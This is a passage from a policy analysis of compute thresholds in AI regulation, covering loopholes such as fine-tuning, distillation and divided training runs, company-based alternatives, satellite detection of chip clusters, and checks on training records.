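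The same approach can work for total computation. Ansari summarises a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so a warning at one tenth of that threshold would come at about 7 million. If Meta had rented the chips for Llama 3.1 from a single provider, its 30.84 million hours would have triggered that warning and another set at 40% of the threshold. If it had used three providers, each would have counted only its own share, so this scheme also needs someone to add up the totals.

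Any of these rules would apply only within one country unless governments cooperated. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can turn to others, including providers abroad.

### Identifying cloud customers

Adding up a customer's use requires knowing which accounts at different companies belong to that customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department on 29 January 2024, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to set up written programmes for identifying foreign customers. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024) compares these programmes to those of banks. The 2023 order had asked for similar checks by resellers, including records of each foreign customer's name, address,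 means of payment and internet addresses. Without such checks, a customer who rents through a reseller might appear in the provider's records only under the reseller's name.

Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty applied when a provider had "knowledge" of the training, which a provider hosting a third of a divided run might not have had. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the department had not yet settled the technical definition of a large model. If it had kept the order's interim definition, which required training on a single cluster that met the threshold, no provider would have had to report a run spread over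 smaller clusters, even if every provider had known about it.

The proposal also did not cover American customers or the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, according to McClafferty and Mince's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). It would have established who many customers were, but it had no mechanism for adding up what they used.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, objected that customer identification was expensive, especially for small firms, and ineffective at reducing abuse of cloud services. The objection has some merit against the proposal, which would have covered foreign customers of every size, most of whom rent too little computing power to train a large model. It is weaker against a requirement that applies only to customers renting at least several thousand AI chips, because checking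 a customer costs very little compared with the rent.

Commerce appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not enacted. Executive Order 14110, one of its legal bases, has been revoked, but the rule also rested on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. A White House notice of March 2026 lists the 2021 order among the measures taken under the same national emergency and mentions no revocation. The department could probably still adopt the identification requirements, but to require the reports on AI training it would need a new legal basis or a new argument based on the 2021 order.

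### Prohibiting the division itself

Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains the closest equivalent to the banking offence. It requires governments to move all clusters above the limit into monitored facilities, and says that they may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade this requirement. They also may not split up a cluster so that it no longer meets the definition. Small groups of chips can remain unmonitored as long as nobody joins them into a larger cluster, moves them between sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for prohibited training.

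A prohibition like this is easier to enforce if inspectors know what hardware existed before. The draft therefore requires a register of every covered cluster that lists the type, number, location and connections of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If 64 chips left a registered cluster and only 48 arrived elsewhere, someone would have to account for the other 16.

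The clause is weaker against a buyer who acquires chips in small lots and keeps them apart, because that buyer never had a large cluster to disaggregate. Here the draft relies on "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and on its ban on using small clusters for prohibited training. The draft also binds governments, so each would have to pass a domestic law before the prohibition applied to a company.

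Controls on splitting up clusters also affect ordinary trade, because an owner who breaks up an old cluster and sells the chips in small lots does physically the same thing as one who wants to avoid monitoring. The draft agreement requires notice and approval for transfers, which protects honest sellers but gives officials a say in every sale. That may be acceptable in an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would be excessive for a rule like the 2023 order, which only required owners to report.

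### A memory limit beside the speed limit

Scher and colleagues also limit the memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeds either the speed limit or the memory limit is covered. The memory limit is meant to prevent prohibited training across many small clusters. If each cluster trains its own copy of the model, each needs enough memory for the whole model, and adding clusters doesn't reduce that requirement.

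Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, to hold the parameter, the adjustment being made to it and some running averages. At that rate, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, would need about five times as much.

A speed limit alone doesn't have this effect, because chips differ in how much memory they have. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The speed limit would allow 16 H200s, with 2,256 gigabytes in total, while the memory limit allows nine.

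People who only run models would be most affected. One of the leading open models takes up around 1,000 gigabytes, so it just fits on an unmonitored cluster, with little room left for the data of each conversation. If open models grow much larger, anyone who wants to run one on their own hardware will have to accept monitoring. Developers can also train smaller models that fit within the limit, and better methods make those models more capable over time.

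Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough to address distributed training. If it isn't, governments could reduce the permitted cluster size further, but they would then have to track many more owners, and more intrusively. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, small owners might have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

A memory limit is useful only where the permitted clusters are very small. It would make no difference at the scale of the 2023 order, because even a cluster with a hundredth of the threshold capacity has ample memory to train the leading open models.

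## How a capable model can stay below a total-compute threshold

Training a model more slowly or dividing the hardware doesn't keep it below a total-compute threshold. A highly capable model can stay below the threshold in three other ways. Its developer may have used computation that the law doesn't count. The model may have inherited abilities from an earlier model, whose training used most of the computation. Or the developer may have needed fewer operations because it had better methods or data. Better counting rules can address uncounted computation and, in part, inherited abilities, but not better methods or data, because these reduce the number of operations actually performed.

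Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques: fine-tuning a model, training one with the help of an existing model, enlarging an existing model, and using more computation when a model answers. For each technique, they estimate how much training compute it saves and propose a change to the law. They wrote around the end of 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force and the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines. Later rules have closed some of the gaps they describe. They also warn that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings.

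### Further training that a rule may not count

Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pre-training and differs only in the amount of computation, the data and the effect. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 9 × 10^25. Each run is below the American threshold of 10^26 if counted alone, but together they total 1.8 × 10^26.

| Rule | Treatment of the second run | Over 10^26? |
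|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| SB 1047 | Counted only if the starting model was already above 10^26 | Apparently not |
| SB 53 | Added to the first | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal | Added if it exceeds 15% of the first | Yes |

The order's phrase "was trained" most naturally covers all of a model's training, but Pistillo and Villalobos consider the question open.

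SB 1047 did mention fine-tuning, but left a clearer gap. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models made by fine-tuning such a "covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 more. The California State Assembly analysed a version with this structure, and the final text also required the fine-tuning to cost at least $10 million. Neither part of the definition mentioned fine-tuning a model that started below 10^26. However, the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model that was already covered or derived from a covered one, so a regulator could reasonably have argued that further training of a smaller model wasn't legally fine-tuning. A court could then have treated it as ordinary training and added the two runs together.

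The compute total in California's SB 53 is cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. So in the example, the model crosses the threshold after 10^25 operations of the second run, about a ninth of the way through.

Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so the equivalent case is two runs of 9 × 10^24. If the same provider carries out both, the European Commission would add them to get 1.8 × 10^25. If a different company carries out the second run, another rule applies.

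### The European one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) says the rule never applies to the original provider.

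In the European example, the second company uses as much computation as the first, so it clearly becomes a provider. Its total would include the first company's training and come to 1.8 × 10^25, so the Commission would presume that the model poses systemic risk.

A modifier's duties normally cover only the modification. For example, it has to summarize only the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

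Many modifiers won't know the original model's training compute. If they can't estimate it either, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For a model that took 10^27 operations, a modifier who knows the total can use 3.3 × 10^26 before becoming a provider, while one who can't estimate it can use only 3.3 × 10^24.

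The one-third rule also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The first company stayed below 10^25, and the second used less than a third of the original amount, so under the rule's assumption neither is the provider of a model above the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities.

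### Where the 15 per cent comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that American law count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. Below that, they argue, fine-tuning rarely creates new general abilities. When they wrote, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

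They derive the figure from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla. It measures a model's test loss, meaning its errors in predicting text it hasn't seen. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in loss at about 1%, so an improvement must reach about 2% before one can be 95% sure that it is real. They take loss to fall in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. Reducing the loss to 98% of its former value then multiplies C by

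0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula omits the part of the loss that further training can't remove. In the Chinchilla paper, an exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the removable part, and a separate constant of 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language itself. The paper's formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, so only about 0.25 is removable. A 2% improvement in the whole loss takes away nearly a sixth of that removable part, which would require about three times as much computation, not 14.4% more. A detectable fall in loss also isn't the same as a new ability. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved a model's test results with 0.1–1% of its pre-training computation.

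Their example of the rule doesn't follow either. They write that with a 15% limit, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold. But 15% more training would bring such a model to only about 1.7 × 10^25, well short of the threshold of 10^26. A model would have to start at about 8.7 × 10^25 to reach 10^26 with 15% more training. Perhaps they confused the compute used for the original model with the compute used for the modification, since 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of 10^26.

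The 15% is therefore better understood as a convenient dividing line than as the point where new abilities appear. Used this way, it does little harm, because the largest total it could miss is 1.15 × 10^26.

Because of reinforcement learning, the rule would now count much of the leading developers' ordinary work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates that training after pre-training takes 10–20% of total compute, and they expect the share to rise. For Reflection's Beam model, the chips that updated parameters during reinforcement learning may have used up to 60% as much computation as pre-training did. In 2026, Ansari still gave the figure as less than 1%. That remains reasonable for someone adapting a finished model to a narrow task, but not for a developer building a frontier model. The rule should count the leading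 developers' later training, but it is simpler to add up everything the original developer does and keep a percentage test for other companies, as the Commission does.

### Learning from an existing model

In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" that somebody has already trained. The student is usually smaller, and it needs less computation because the teacher's answers are more instructive than raw text. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained teachers demonstrate a task to a student, which may go on to outperform them. Reincarnation is their term for reusing earlier agents in other ways, so that a new one needn't start from nothing. They estimate that these techniques can save up to about ten times the computation, based on results such as these:

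| Comparison | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Best distilled language models, against undistilled ones with equal results | 60% less computation |
| Orca, a distilled model, against ChatGPT | 10 times less computation |
| MiniMA, distilled from Llama 2, against its teacher | 50 times less computation |
| Kickstarted agent, against one trained from nothing | 9.6 times fewer steps |
| Reincarnated agent, to match an earlier one | 10–15 times less computation |
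| Reincarnated agent, to surpass an earlier one | 2–5 times less computation |

Only some of these comparisons are between equally capable models. It doesn't matter much to a regulator that a student model used a tenth or a fiftieth of its teacher's compute if the student is also less capable. For language models, the most relevant figure is the 60% saving at equal performance, which is a 2.5-fold reduction in compute. Tenfold is a reasonable upper limit, but it overstates the typical saving.

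Distillation has since become a standard way to produce small models that reason well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47.0% when trained directly with reinforcement learning instead. This suggests that a small model can gain more from a strong model's examples than from extensive reinforcement learning, though the comparison doesn't show how much computation one method takes relative to the other.

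Neither the order nor the AI Act mentions distillation. The Commission's guidelines now exclude the teacher's training from the student's total but count the computation used to generate training text that isn't public. Generating that text takes fairly little computation. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so writing a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23, or 2% of the European threshold. The student's total therefore leaves out most of the computation behind its abilities.

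Pistillo and Villalobos propose regulating any student whose teacher was above the threshold. This would cover a developer that trains a very large teacher, never releases it and sells only the student. It works if the same company owns both models, but a company that trains its student on a competitor's model usually can't find out the teacher's total compute. They also propose dividing the threshold by ten for student models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. That would need no information about the teacher, but it would penalise a developer that cut its compute by a factor of 2.5 as if it had cut it by a factor of ten. The law would also have to define how much machine-written text makes a model a student.

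Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student model just below 10^25 FLOP that is nearly as capable as its teacher, and says that staying below the threshold may not help its developer. The AI Act also allows models to be classified using technical tools, including benchmarks. For distillation, this is a better solution than adjusting the threshold, because tests measure the student's ability directly, regardless of its source.

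### Enlarging an existing model

In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger model and trains the result, which learns faster than a model of that size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved 20% to 76% of the computation. The highest figure comes from an image classification model. For language models, the same experiment saved 39% and 60%, while another method saved 45% and 22.5%. All of these models were tiny by current standards, and savings may differ at 10^25 operations.

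An expanded model could fall outside the rules in two situations. First, the small model's training and the expansion might each be below the threshold but exceed it together, as with fine-tuning. The order was unclear about whether the two should be added, SB 1047 covered an expanded model only if the small model was already above 10^26, and the European total includes both stages. Second, the two stages together might be below the threshold even though the expanded model performs as well as one trained from scratch with compute above it. None of the three texts addresses this second situation.

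For expanded models, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25, to match a halving of the compute needed, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. The European figures would be ten times lower. A separate rule for expanded models seems hard to justify. If training methods improve threefold each year, ordinary progress halves the compute needed in less than eight months, and no law lowers its threshold to account for that. Counting the compute from both stages is easier and addresses the clearer part of the gap.

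### More computation when the model answers

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute for each one. The model may reason at length before answering, or produce many answers from which a program selects the best. This compute isn't used for training, so the order, the AI Act and SB 1047 all left it out of their totals.

Pistillo and Villalobos measure the extra computation against a baseline, which is the number of operations per token a model needs if its developer balances size and data as efficiently as possible. The baseline rises roughly with the square root of the training total, and is about 10^11 for a model trained with 10^24 operations. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline improves a model about as much as 100 times as much training would. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving, but in mathematics and coding, using 100,000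 to a million times the baseline is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training.

This gap is limited because the developer has to spend the extra compute on every answer. For example, suppose one model is trained with 10^26 operations and uses 10^12 per token, while another is trained with 10^24 and uses 10^14 per token, a thousand times its baseline. The smaller model saves about 10^26 operations in training but uses about 10^14 more for each token, so the saving is gone after about a trillion tokens. Ten million users who each request 10,000 tokens a day would reach that point in ten days. Heavy inference is therefore a poor way to run a mass-market service below a threshold, but it could suit a developer who uses the model privately or for a few valuable tasks.

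The release of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 made this a practical problem. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and it did better the longer it reasoned. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned about its smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding and was almost certainly below 10^26. A Microsoft paper put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though that may be wrong. At that size, pre-training would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. It would have needed only about 17 trillion to reach the European threshold, so o1-mini may well have been above that threshold but below the American one.

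Estimates of how far reasoning can replace training vary widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a lecture by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who compared the approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues more cautiously that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might not be able to use most of it well, because getting past each plateau takes substantial research.

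Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting excess inference compute into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10^15 at inference instead of 10^11. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude and so treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 operations. The increase is actually four orders of magnitude, though the result may still hold because most abilities plateau after two or three.

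The bigger difficulty is that the total would depend on how the model is used. The same model could be below the threshold for a customer who wants quick answers and above it for one who pays for long reasoning, and the developer of a downloadable model wouldn't know which its users had chosen. Pistillo and Villalobos also concede that regulators would struggle to monitor mathematics and coding, where hundreds of fairly small models could qualify. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a possible fix, a second, lower threshold that a developer could at least check before release.

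### How better methods lower what a threshold catches

Algorithmic progress, or improvement in training methods, lets developers reach a given ability with fewer operations each year. Barnett collects estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall, which works out at a factor of about five a year. The table shows how many operations later developers would need for an ability that, by assumption, takes 10^26 operations with today's best methods.

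| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 times | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations today will fall below the European threshold of 10^25 in about two years. If it improves fivefold each year, this will take about 17 months.

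The estimates probably differ partly because they count different gains. A study of how well models predict text leaves out the gains from later fine-tuning and reasoning, while a study of test scores captures them. The highest estimate can't have applied to general ability for long. If methods had improved 60-fold every year since early 2023, a model that took 10^25 operations to train then would now take about 6 × 10^18, or roughly four hours on one H100. Rates of three to five times a year are easier to reconcile with the amount of compute developers still use.

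Even at those rates, a fixed threshold protects against a fixed danger for only a limited time. One H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. If progress is threefold a year, a one-year run on that chip could train the equivalent of today's 10^26-operation model about eight years from now. At fivefold, it could do so in under six. Barnett expects that compute-based regulation would probably become unworkable around when a single consumer chip is enough.

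Heim and Koessler point out that, for a given method, a developer that stays below the threshold by using less computation gets a less capable and generally less dangerous model. They regard better methods as gradual progress that regulators can follow, rather than as circumvention. The leading developers also have the better methods, and they use them on ever larger runs. A total-compute threshold can therefore keep identifying the most advanced models long after some dangerous models fall below it.

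Fixed compute thresholds cover more models each year because training budgets grow and chips improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator with a fixed threshold would then have many more models to supervise, including some unremarkable ones, while equally capable models below the threshold would not automatically come to its attention.

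### Hooker's criticism and the replies

The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), which calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote it while she headed Cohere For AI, the research group of the AI developer Cohere. The group's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents the argument to policymakers. Cohere had a commercial interest in the question, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

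Hooker argues that size has become a poor guide to ability. On a public ranking of open models, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon had over 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much training compute. The example still supports Hooker, since the model trained with less compute performed better, but it does so less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

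She also doubts that anyone can say where a threshold belongs. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, but they are much less reliable for predicting which practical abilities appear at which scale. She points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. The order's lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models shows the difficulty. One protein model soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing to pose a clearly new kind of risk. Some general models could work with biological sequences but weren't subject to the lower threshold because biology wasn't their main training data.

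Her alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models by an index of several measures, including computation and tests for the risks that worry them, and examine the top 5–10%. Governments already adjust some limits this way, such as the European poverty line, which is 60% of median income. A percentile would keep the workload predictable and would always cover models in current use. However, a developer can calculate its operations before training but can't know how its model will rank against models that don't exist yet. The rules would also have to require every developer to report, so that regulators could compile the ranking.

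Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which they think should serve only as a first filter. They agree that direct measures of ability are better proxies for risk, but these are harder to obtain and come late. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that mistakes do little harm when companies only have to register a model, since some would just do more paperwork than intended. This argument is convincing for models that a threshold covers unnecessarily, but it doesn't address dangerous models that the threshold misses, the problem raised by Hooker's small models and Pistillo and Villalobos's four techniques.

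Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answers that concern in part. It acknowledges that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation, so new dangers should appear in those models first. This justifies using a threshold to watch for a new danger. But models trained with less computation will later pose the same danger, and a threshold set at the original level won't cover them.

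Regular revision would help if governments carried it out. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts the AI Act, under which the Commission can change the threshold itself, with SB 53, which only requires an annual reassessment. It wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by their capabilities. An early draft of SB 1047 had a similar clause, which covered any model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The threshold would have fallen automatically as methods improved, but developers would have had to predict test results before training. The legislature replaced the clause with a plain number.

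Capability tests also have drawbacks as the condition for regulating a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brought legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for it. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but impractical for now, and advises against relying on training compute alone. The most defensible rule seems to combine a total-compute threshold, which decides who must test, with a power to designate models below it when tests or experience show a need.

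### Thresholds based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company. Their illustrative text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The same rules would then apply to all of its models, including small ones like o1-mini, and nobody would need to add up operations to decide whether the law applied.

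Ball and Ramakrishnan expect adding up a model's training operations to become increasingly hard. A law must say whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts, or computation from a model that keeps learning while customers use it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gives continual learning as a reason to stop treating "the model" as the unit of regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a harder case, in which a regulated model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Under a company-based rule, none of these questions affects whether the developer is covered. The developer would report regularly on new abilities in any of its systems, so the point at which a modified model counts as a new one would also matter less.

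A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, as an owner might divide a cluster. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot among so few firms, and banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control. A more serious objection is that spending, like compute, is a proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can develop influential and potentially risky models, and warns that company-level thresholds may also catch large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only AI research spending towards their $1 billion threshold, which largely addresses the concern about firms from other industries but not the one about small organisations. They accept that their approach wouldn't be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the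 leading companies.

They also consider a mixed version, in which training a single model above 10^26 would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. This would be a sensible use of a total-compute threshold, because a developer that had crossed it once couldn't escape the law by making its next model smaller. The law would still not cover a company that had never trained a large model and had relied on other companies' models as teachers.

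### Whether developers design models to a threshold

There appears to be no documented case of a developer choosing a model's size or training method to stay below a legal threshold, though the literature describes incentives to do so. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who wrote in 2024 that the European threshold encourages providers to "optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the same incentive wherever the counting rules leave room for interpretation. Neither work names a company that has acted on it.

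The lack of cases is only weak evidence that developers don't deliberately avoid the thresholds. If many were designing to the European threshold, an unusual number of models would probably fall just below 10^25, but most leading developers no longer publish the figures needed to check. Ciarfaglia and colleagues checked EngGPT2 against the European threshold, but the model was so far below it that they had no need to design around it. The techniques also have commercial uses, since a distilled model is cheaper to run, an expanded one is cheaper to train, and customers will pay for better reasoning. Because a developer can nearly always give a commercial reason for a small model, a ban on deliberate avoidance, like the one in banking law, would be difficult to enforce. Regulators don't have to prove the developer's motive under rules that count every stage of training or test the finished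 model.

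## What outsiders can check: hardware capacity and past use

An outsider can check a cluster's capacity much more easily than the total computation used to train a model. The chips sit in a building, draw power and come from a handful of manufacturers, so an outsider can estimate their combined speed without the owner's help. The training total depends on how the chips were used in the past, and after a run they look no different from chips that spent the same months answering users' questions. An outsider can work out the finished model's size from its parameters, but not how much text the developer trained it on.

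Capacity does limit the total. Reflection pre-trained Beam for 21.9 days on a cluster with a peak of 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, which could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. Someone who knew only the hardware and the dates could be sure that pre-training stayed below 10^26 operations, but not that it stayed below 10^25, although the real figure was about a third of that. A more exact figure requires records, which regulators have so far taken on trust. Ansari finds that the AI Act, the 2023 American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all relied on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

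### How small a site can be and still be visible

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The most visible sign is the cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site may occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Data centres that draw less power use more ordinary cooling equipment.

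| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to 10^25 operations at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 9.6 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 8 years |

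The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, which trained a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. Four sites are weak evidence for where the limit lies, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller ones. Still, satellites might miss slow training runs, because the 8,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 operations in a year would draw only 7 or 8 megawatts.

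Electricity records are of limited help in identifying AI clusters. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 such mines. A site that generates its own power doesn't appear in the utility's records at all. Internet traffic also reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. Sensors placed near a site can detect the vibration of its cooling compressors, even underground, but someone must already suspect the site.

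Sales records account for many more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI's database of large sites covered about 15% of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, but Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch traced 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

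A million H100s working together at 40% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in under three days. They would also draw about 1,000 megawatts, so nobody could easily hide them in one place. A more realistic worry is a cluster of 10,000, which would need about 290 days and is at the edge of what satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect that hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A government could therefore be fairly confident of finding clusters near the order's threshold of about 101,000 H100s, but not those a tenth as large.

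New chips are easier to trace than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at their factories could record each chip before its first sale. This would stop the number of untraced chips from growing, though it wouldn't locate chips already sold.

Satellite images and invoices don't show how chips are connected, and those connections determine whether a site counts as one cluster or several. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypted links between chips that could let an owner prove which ones work together. The links could also limit how many chips anyone can connect. This would require changing the hardware, and the paper treats it as a research question.

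### Records of past use

An electricity meter is the nearest thing to a physical record of past computation. An H100 and its cooling use roughly a kilowatt, so a run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million kilowatt-hours, whether it lasts a month or three years. A site that has used only 10 million kilowatt-hours since it opened can't have hosted the whole run, but a total of 100 million doesn't show that it did, because the electricity could have been used for anything. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead an inspector to mistake other work for training.

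A usage log is more specific, because it records which job each chip worked on and when. Cloud companies keep similar records for billing, but an inspector who distrusts the operator needs a log that the operator can't rewrite. In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory and computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if any of the parameters change. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but if the inspector later asks which run a snapshot came from, the developer has to produce a record that matches the hash.

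That record is a training transcript, which includes the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. To test it, the inspector picks two saved copies, repeats the training steps between them and compares the result with the later copy. If the developer had declared 1,000 steps but performed 10,000, the repeated training would produce a different model. Shavit suggests doing this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because mathematical proofs that would keep the model entirely secret take too much computation at this scale.

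*SciCheck* (2026) tested how often re-running stretches of training exposes a false record. The forger in the test skipped some stretches and saved the same copy of the model at the start and end of each. If a share s of the training never happened and the verifier re-runs k randomly chosen stretches, the chance that the forgery passes is at most (1 − s)^k. The results for ten stretches were close to this bound.

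| Share of training skipped | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The worst result came from one type of network, for which 22 of 45 forged runs (49%) passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten draws had landed on a skipped stretch, so the runs passed because of chance in the sampling rather than a faulty comparison. However, the forgeries were crude. A verifier has to tolerate some difference between the original and the repeat, and the loosest tolerance in the paper was 84% of the distance the model moved during a stretch. A forger whose false copy fell within the tolerance would have passed.

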